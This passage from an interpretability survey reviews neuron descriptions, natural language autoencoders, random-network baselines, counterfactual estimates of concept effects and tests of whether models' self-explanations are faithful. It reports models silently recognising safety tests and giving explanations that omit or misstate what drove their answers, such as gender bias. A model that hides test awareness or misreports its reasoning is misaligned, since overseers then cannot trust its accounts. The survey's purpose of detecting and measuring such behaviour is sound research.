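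Such a neuron can have a description that predicts its firing well without covering how it contributes to the model's prediction. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that scores from the OpenAI loop had almost no correlation with people's ratings of a variable's output words. A description of the neuron's output is more useful for explaining a prediction. For example, "adds John" directly explains why the model wrote "John", which a reader would have to guess from "fires on passages about password cracking".

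Looking at outputs helped with two other old objections to neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The many neurons behind a recalled fact generally represent concepts related to it, so a list of them would at least be readable. Shone and Dunlap also report that adding a neuron's w to the activation steered models about as well as methods that need training.

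Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 figure was only 1.7%, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

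Tigges and colleagues have a good argument for ignoring weak activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better a description fits it. But an average over ordinary text can hide a few predictions that depend on many weak activations, so the small rise in loss doesn't show that every explanation can ignore them.

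Other work also finds that sparse autoencoders have less of an advantage than researchers once thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This let them trace which neurons lead to a given output without training a second model.

The evidence from image models is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with the directions that PCA finds in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The neurons accounted for less of what the network did and were harder for people to understand. This may be a fault of older networks. Cammarata blames the messy neurons of another early image model on its architecture, and reports that ordinary improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons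 in its last layer easy to interpret.

All the language models in these neuron studies have public weights. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures, although some of the work probably carries over. The blogger also notes that people wanted interpretability largely to predict what models would do in new situations. A description based on a fixed collection of text is little help in predicting how a neuron behaves on text unlike anything in the collection.

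### Translating an activation into prose

A concept explainer can describe a whole activation instead of naming neurons one by one. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation h, scaled to a suitable size, replaces that token's usual vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all. It does not receive the text that produced the activation.

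The reconstructor reads only the description z. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, and a final linear step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of h. The error to minimise is

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor can be trained in the ordinary way because its correct output, the real h, is known. The verbaliser has no correct description to learn from, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. A description receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to h, and the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that received high rewards. A penalty keeps its language from drifting too far.

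The process fails when it starts from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. In some early runs, the reconstruction improved while the text became garbled. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. To produce these, they gave Opus a piece of text and asked which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next.

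Those summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing, made by another model that saw only the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The finished descriptions may sound like insight into a model largely because the summaries' style persists through the later training.

To report how good the reconstruction is, they use the fraction of variance explained:

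FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4 and the full training 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the descriptions leave out 30% of the variation between activations, and the figure doesn't show whether the missing part matters for the output.

The researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as working out facts about a user from an activation. Results improved during training for three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. An LLM that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests compare stages of training but don't show that the method beats simpler ones.

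They also checked whether the verbaliser encodes information in word choice or order in a way that only the reconstructor can use. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

None of this shows that the described content affects the model's output. For that, the researchers edited descriptions and turned the edits back into activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already settled on its rhyme. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and computed

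Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

They then rescaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at that point. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had instructions to give an odd number, but its prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no numbers. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model used, but it comes from one artificial prompt, and the behaviour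 was so fragile that the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that isn't in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked many descriptions against the original texts and found a substantial share of their statements false. The share stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

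Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specifics such as names and quotations, and most false statements were still related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual statement was true.

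One likely reason is that the verbaliser is a complete language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation encodes only that a text is about a restaurant and that the writer is angry, a verbaliser could add "complains about slow service" because that complaint is common in angry restaurant reviews. Sparse autoencoders are less prone to this error, since each feature value comes from a simple calculation on the activation.

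Readers can check a description's claims about a text against the original, but they have nothing comparable for checking claims about the model, such as that it had recognised a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, signs of recognition in the descriptions became rarer or stayed level. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 test sets, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also appeared in two of 50 transcripts of real coding work (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests.

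These comparisons support using the descriptions to rank situations, but not trusting any single description. The researchers use the method mainly to get ideas that they then check by other means. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

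The method also requires a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. After training, describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Explanations of an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran the standard analysis of the time. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested thousands of measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

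*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to discover. Researchers have still obtained plausible explanations from such networks using word highlights, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene in the calculation.

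One can find sentiment in an untrained BERT because random weights still turn "awful" and "delicious" into different lists of numbers. Averaged over a review, the activations therefore preserve a good deal of information about which words it contains. A linear classifier trained on labelled reviews can use that information to tell praise from complaint, but the classifier learns this distinction from the labels, since the untrained BERT only re-encodes the words.

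The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. If T is the score of an explanation, such as the accuracy of that linear classifier, one computes T for the trained network and again for B networks with random weights. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. For large models, some comparisons need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomising only some of the layers.

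In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to detect sentiment in 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using activations from a BERT with only its general training and from 100 randomised copies. Classifiers trained on the real BERT's activations did far better than guessing at every layer. However, they were not distinguishable in the test from classifiers trained on the random copies at any layer, although the gap tended to widen in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the real BERT's classifiers did better than those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers.

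Many studies offer accuracy in finding a concept as evidence that a model represents it, but this result shows that the accuracy can come almost entirely from the words in the input. BERT may still represent sentiment, and a BERT trained to classify reviews might well pass.

Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks also yield features that seem to have a clear meaning. Ordinary text may already have the structure that the autoencoder picks up, with the random network mostly preserving it, or the network may add some of that structure itself. In either case, a feature with a convincing name and consistent examples may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned.

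Testing whether a concept affects the output removes much of this doubt, but it can miss concepts that matter, because large networks often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own. If a restaurant classifier can recognise a complaint about service in two places, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Overdetermination also means that several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test, so the test may support one without ruling out the others.

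## How is the effect of a concept on a prediction measured?

Rewriting the text to change a concept avoids the problem of overdetermination, because the change affects every path to the output. The concept's effect is the resulting change in the prediction, which can be measured without access to activations. However, it is difficult to change one concept without changing anything else in the text.

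### Why comparing groups of reviews misleads

It would be easier to compare existing reviews, subtracting the average prediction for reviews with bad service from the average for reviews with good service. But restaurants with good service often have good food too. Suppose a classifier ignores service and gives a 0.9 probability of "positive" when the food is good and 0.2 when it is bad. If the food is good in 80% of the reviews with good service and 30% of those with bad service, the two averages are

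good service: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

bad service: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The difference of 0.35 makes service look important even though the classifier ignores it. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because the two groups would still differ in food. Food is a confounder, meaning it occurs together with the concept under study and also affects the prediction.

Confounders can also be features that nobody thought to label. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score an LLM's answers. If the negative texts in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference between their average scores measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment.

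### The effect on one text and the average effect

Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x in which concept C has the value c. The individual concept effect of changing that value to c′ is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u stands for everything else behind the text, such as the rest of the meal and the reviewer's style. The expression do(C = c′) means that someone sets the concept to c′, as opposed to selecting texts that already have that value. E is an average over the texts that could result. In practice, researchers usually estimate the effect from one counterfactual text x′:

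individual effect ≈ f(x′) − f(x)

The average concept effect compares the same two settings across all texts:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Its estimate is the mean of the individual effects.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.80 probability of being positive. Someone then edits the review so that the service is bad and everything else stays the same, and the probability drops to 0.35. The effect of the change in service on the prediction is 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45. An explanation that predicted an effect of −0.10 is off by 0.35.

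Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If adding loud music to a review raises the probability by 0.3 for a bar and lowers it by 0.3 for a quiet restaurant, the average effect is zero, although the music mattered both times. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares concept effects with the concepts a model cites in its own explanations. Because effects can cancel out in this way, it assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size but lets the direction differ between questions.

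### CEBaB's human rewrites

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for testing whether explanation methods predict these effects correctly. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, one aspect at a time, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts including the originals. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five. Five workers judged whether each text was positive or negative about each of four aspects, or didn't mention it, and five gave the text a star rating.

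The majority judgement matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases. The benchmark then pairs texts whose labels differ in only one aspect. The paired texts may still differ in ways the labels don't cover, such as price or tone, and many workers rewrote a large part of the review to reach their goal.

The table shows how many stars a review gained on average when one aspect went from negative to positive, first in the workers' ratings and then in the predictions of a BERT classifier.

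| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects are in the same order in both. But service affected BERT's predictions about 45% more than it affected people's judgments. An explanation of BERT should give the effect of service as 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to how people judge restaurants.

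The benchmark scores an explanation method by comparing the effect the method predicts for each pair of texts with the observed effect, then averaging the errors. Each effect is a list of five changes in probability, one for each possible star rating, so the benchmark uses three measures of the distance between two effects. The first compares only their direction, the second only their size, and the third both.

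They tested six methods, including the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues, against a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review that has the concept values intended for the rewritten one, and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for that review. No method beat the baseline overall, and only two matched the best result on any measure. One deletes information about a concept from the activations, and the other fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concept values.

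The comparison was uneven because the baseline and the regression used both the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods used neither. Concept activation vectors measure the response to a tiny step in activation space, which differs from the effect of replacing good service with bad. Their poor result shows that they can't be used to estimate a concept's effect, but they may still be useful for their original purpose.

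### Letting an LLM write the counterfactual

Human rewrites are too expensive for routine use. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write them instead. They prompted it to change one concept while holding the listed confounders fixed.

Whether a rewrite should change other concepts too depends on which effect is being measured. Suppose a patient reports a severe cough and a sore throat, and the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the cough's direct effect on a predicted diagnosis, the rewrite should make the cough milder and leave the sore throat unchanged. To measure the total effect, the rewrite may also ease the sore throat. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for rewrites to measure the total effect, it eased the sore throat in one version and left it almost unchanged in another.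 They therefore recommend averaging over several rewrites.

Their second approach, matching, needs no LLM once it is set up and can be up to 1,000 times faster. It searches existing texts that have the new concept value for the one most similar to the original. They measure similarity with an embedding model trained to place a review close to its correct rewrites and to real reviews with the right concept values, and away from rewrites that changed the wrong concept.

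The table gives the average error on CEBaB across five sentiment models, 24 kinds of concept change and the three distance measures. Lower is better.

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
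| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts gave lower error than every form of matching, and averaging over ten texts improved every method. Matching did worse mainly because the collection had too few good candidates. When the researchers added the human rewrites to the collection, the error of their trained matching method fell to 0.09.

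### What the ranking theorem assumes

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using counterfactual texts. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, while no method that uses only existing texts, their concept values and the model's predictions can guarantee this.

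A simplified case shows why existing texts aren't enough. Suppose good service and high prices always occur together in the reviews. One model ignores both, while another adds 0.2 for good service and subtracts 0.2 for high prices. The two models give the same prediction for every existing review, so any method limited to those data must explain both the same way. Yet changing the service from good to bad while keeping the high prices leaves the first model's output unchanged and lowers the second's by 0.2. In the actual proof, the second variable is hidden and the model has direct access to it. A text classifier would have to infer that variable from the text, so the proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

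The positive half of the theorem depends on an assumption about the errors in the rewrites. If x* is the perfect counterfactual text and x′ the approximate one, then

f(x′) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The errors must cancel out on average for the estimated average effect to be correct. Any ranking based on it is then correct too. But if the LLM always makes a review more polished and the classifier favours polished writing, the errors all push the estimate in the same direction, and averaging over more rewrites won't remove them.

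### LIBERTy reverses the ranking

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced human rewrites with texts from an artificial world whose rules they wrote themselves. They built three datasets of about 900 to 1,300 pairs each, covering interviews with nurses about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words, and at least eight concepts influence one another. For nurses, one rule is

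seniority = 0.4 × age + 0.1 × (gender + race) + 0.3 × (experience + licence) + noise

Each characteristic has a numerical code, and the result is rounded to one of four levels. GPT-4o then writes the interview from the concept values, a persona and a template. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it with the same noise, and has GPT-4o write the interview again with the same persona and template. GPT-4o always outputs the most probable next token, so the wording doesn't vary by chance.

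The comparison covered five models, from a fine-tuned DeBERTa to GPT-4o. The second column of numbers shows how often a method correctly identified which of two concept changes would raise a label's probability more. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
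| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Matching beats LLM rewrites on LIBERTy, the opposite of the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that LLMs scored well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, who also make small changes to the original text, while LIBERTy tests whether a method captures the process that produced the text.

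LIBERTy's references give matching an advantage, however, because the candidate texts are generated by the same artificial rules as the correct answers, whereas Gemini writes its versions without being given those rules. In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from a psychiatric ward to intensive care, because the rules make department depend on gender. The reference effect therefore includes the effect of changing department. To check whether a model treats men and women differently in the same job, an employer needs the direct effect of gender, which is better measured with a rewrite that changes only the gender.

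The choice of prompt also put Gemini at a slight disadvantage, though one too small to explain the reversal. Toker and colleagues say that the best prompt fixed the confounders and let the concepts affected by the change vary, and they used it throughout. But in their own results, Gemini did better when told to fix all other concepts, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and the correct order in 58% of cases instead of 54%.

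The best method's lead also depends on the model being explained. Its encoder is a DeBERTa trained to predict the label, and its error was 0.16 when the model being explained was also a DeBERTa. When that model was GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, while Gemini's rewrites had an error of 0.58. Even the best method in this comparison, from January 2026, got the order of two effects wrong about a quarter of the time.

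LIBERTy can also show how strongly a model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of post-training. The personal statements support this for GPT-4o: changing an applicant's race moved its probabilities by a total of 0.42, compared with 0.72 for DeBERTa. But in the nurse interviews, changing race moved GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.72, more than those of any of the other four models. The texts are also imperfect, as human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in them overall but only 85% in the personal statements.

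### When a rewrite changes more than one concept

Suppose the LLM in the earlier example also changed "excellent lobster" to "decent lobster" when it edited the text to make the service bad. The fall from 0.80 to 0.35 would then combine two effects, perhaps −0.25 for service and −0.20 for food, and attributing the whole −0.45 to service would be wrong.

The simplest safeguards limit how much the text may change. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of LLM judges, sets limits on word overlap and length and, in one prompt, instructs the rewriting model to keep every fact, number and name. Such limits stop large changes but would not catch a single altered adjective.

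A better check is to score the concepts again after the rewrite. Gat and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept and discarded a rewrite from their training examples if it changed a concept that should have stayed fixed. Without this filter, their matching method came to rank faulty rewrites above valid real reviews.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) accept a rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. If a rewrite fails, they tell the LLM which condition it violated and have it try again, up to five times. But the same LLM writes the text, scores the concepts and makes the predictions under study, so it can miss its own mistakes. The researchers recommend checks by people or other models.

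They use the accepted texts to draw a graph of how an LLM's concepts influence one another and its prediction. Forecasts of the prediction based on the concepts with a direct arrow to it are 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than those based on the average alternative set of concepts. This is weak evidence that the arrows show real influence, because many of the alternative sets were smaller and correlation alone can produce a good forecast.

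Reber and colleagues correct for unwanted changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a positive text full of typos gets a reward of 0.70. An LLM makes it negative and also fixes the typos, which is worth 0.10, and the reward falls to 0.40. The apparent effect of sentiment is −0.30. The LLM then makes the negative version positive again, and the reward rises to 0.80. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so the difference between them gives the correct effect:

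0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40

Rewriting twice gives the right average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the target concept. Typo fixes probably meet the first condition. But if the LLM describes the food as worse whenever it describes the service as worse, and improves both in the second rewrite, rewriting twice does not remove the error.

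Even a rewrite that changes only the intended concept has to change some words, and models often change their predictions when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

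They propose comparing every concept change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the tokens. If d measures how far apart the model's probabilities are for two texts, x′ is the text with the changed concept and x″ is the paraphrase, the quantity to test is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x″)

averaged over many texts. In the restaurant example, a fall to 0.35 would be strong evidence of an effect if paraphrases stayed between 0.77 and 0.83, but weak evidence if they ranged from 0.30 to 0.90.

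When Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. But a concept can still have an effect when changing it alters answers about as much as paraphrasing does, because paraphrases may push answers in random directions while a gender swap pushes them consistently in one. They also used a regression that estimates the direction of the effect, and found a clear gender bias when a model sorted short biographies by occupation.

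## Do the concepts a model cites for its answer match those that moved it?

The quickest way to get a concept-based explanation is to ask the model why it gave its answer. Its reply, called a self-explanation, requires no access to activations and usually sounds sensible. Researchers can check whether the reply is true by measuring how much each concept affected the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, the explanations often cited skills, traits and age but never gender.

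Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits a concept that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. The nursing explanations are incomplete because they omit gender.

### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton and colleagues developed a general procedure for questions that include some context, such as a description of a patient:

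1. A second LLM, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the context, with their current values and plausible alternatives.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, giving an explanation each time.
4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as an influence on the answer.

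The effect of a concept is the average of

D(answers to a rewritten question ‖ answers to the original question)

over the rewrites of that concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The mention rate is the share of explanations that cite the concept. The score for a question, called causal concept faithfulness, is the correlation between the effects and the mention rates of its concepts.

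Suppose a model reads a restaurant review, predicts whether the reviewer will return and explains its prediction.

| Concept | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Service | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The average effect is 0.233 and the average mention rate is 0.6. Multiplying each concept's two differences from these averages and adding up the products gives

(0.167 × −0.5) + (−0.183 × 0.3) + (0.017 × 0.2) = −0.135

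Dividing by √(0.0617 × 0.38), where the two numbers are the sums of the squared differences, gives a correlation of about −0.88. The model rarely cites price, which affects its answer most, and nearly always cites service, which has little effect. Swapping the mention rates of price and service would raise the correlation to about 0.95.

A correlation doesn't depend on how high the mention rates are overall. If the model cited price in 4% of its explanations, service in 0.5% and food in 2.5%, the score would be a perfect 1, even though nearly every explanation would omit all three. Most questions also contain only a few concepts, so the score for a single question is unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

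The procedure assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others. If a review mentions both a high bill and the writer's tight budget, and either is enough for the prediction, changing only one will have an effect close to zero. An explanation that correctly cited both would then look unsound. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

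### What the explanations left out

The study tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. Brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

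The intervals overlap too much to show that the oldest model explains itself best. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the GPT models gave the ambiguity of the situation as their reason. But when the rewrite removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had contributed to their refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, and their explanations left this out.

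Swapping the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was the rich one made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose him, but its explanations almost never cited wealth. Its score on this question was still 0.72, because it always cited the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect. Explanations can therefore score fairly high and still omit the influence that matters most to a user. Across the dataset, GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety measures.

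Some medical explanations were both incomplete and unsound. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it. It cited her vital signs every time, although their effect was only 0.07.

### Looking for the cited concepts inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) object in *NeuroFaith* that rewriting tests treat the model as a black box. After a rewrite, the model may base its new answer on some other part of the text. Their method extracts the concepts that a self-explanation cites and looks for each one in the activations that led to the answer. The score is the share of cited concepts found there. It can reveal unsound explanations but not incomplete ones, because it doesn't examine concepts the explanation omits.

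The researchers first applied the method to questions that require two facts. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the self-explanation names Bergman, the researchers check whether Bergman appears in the model's activations using Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to put an activation into words.

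For correct answers, 48.4% of explanations passed with the smallest Gemma 2 model and 68.8% with the largest. Even the largest answered only 22.3% of the questions correctly, so these pass rates cover a minority of the questions. The correct intermediate name appeared in the activations for 48% to 65% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes get the country directly from the film.

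Patchscopes may instead have missed the name. Like natural language autoencoders, it could also add a name that the activation doesn't contain. Even a correct reading wouldn't show that the model used the name to find the country.

For text classification, Bhan and colleagues used a more direct test. They computed a concept activation vector for each concept and subtracted increasing amounts of it from the activation. They then fitted a straight line to the predicted label's probability against the amount subtracted, and used the slope as the concept's importance. The table gives the average share of cited concepts that passed when the prediction was correct.

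| Model | News topics | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 86.6% | 94.8% |

The scores don't rise steadily with model size. They also depend on how well each direction represents its concept. The researchers used a layer if a linear classifier could detect the concept there with an F1 above 60%, which is a low bar. A language model had supplied the concept labels, which came from the work on CT-CBM. A low score may therefore reflect a poor direction instead of a false explanation.

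*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies a similar removal test to written reasoning. It finds the concepts active both in the reasoning and when the model answers, removes them from the activations that produce the answer, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. If the probability hardly falls, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

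### The case for self-explanations

An imperfect explanation can still tell people something true about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's self-explanations help an observer predict its answers to related questions. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

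In a typical question, a model reads a short profile of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. Another LLM, the predictor, then sees a similar profile and has to guess what the first model will say about it. The predictor always knows the first model's original answer, and guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain, is

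gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations remove 30% of the predictor's errors. A negative gain means the explanations mislead the predictor.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, every model had a positive average gain, ranging from 0.11 to 0.37. The result held with different prompts, predictors and levels of similarity between profiles, and when the models' reasoning traces replaced their explanations. A perfect gain of 1 was impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always predicted the most likely answer would have had a gain of 0.78, so the measured 0.36 was almost half the maximum.

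The design also avoids some weaknesses of rewriting one concept at a time. The second profile comes from real data, whereas the method from *Walk the Talk?* produced medically inconsistent patients when Mayne and colleagues applied it to breast cancer profiles. The second profile can also differ in two features, so the test covers cases in which one feature changes how much another matters.

To test whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were slightly but consistently more useful. With the replacements, the gain fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 models, the largest drop, and from 0.350 to 0.332 for Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge, and it is too consistent to dismiss as chance.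 But explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings still provided around nine-tenths of the gain. Much of a self-explanation's usefulness may therefore come from general knowledge of how capable models judge such cases.

Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

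When the models predicted income, a change in education or occupation raised the risk of a highly misleading explanation by at least a quarter, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. Hidden social bias did not explain most of the failures. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

### Why the tests disagree

Luo and colleagues, who include Matton, used both measures on the same newer models. They tested the models on social bias questions and on factual questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. Of the factual questions, they kept only those where the hint had changed the model's answer.

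| Model | Questions | Correlation of effects and mentions | Prediction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Social bias | 0.780 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Social bias | 0.733 | 0.054 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Social bias | 0.622 | 0.102 |
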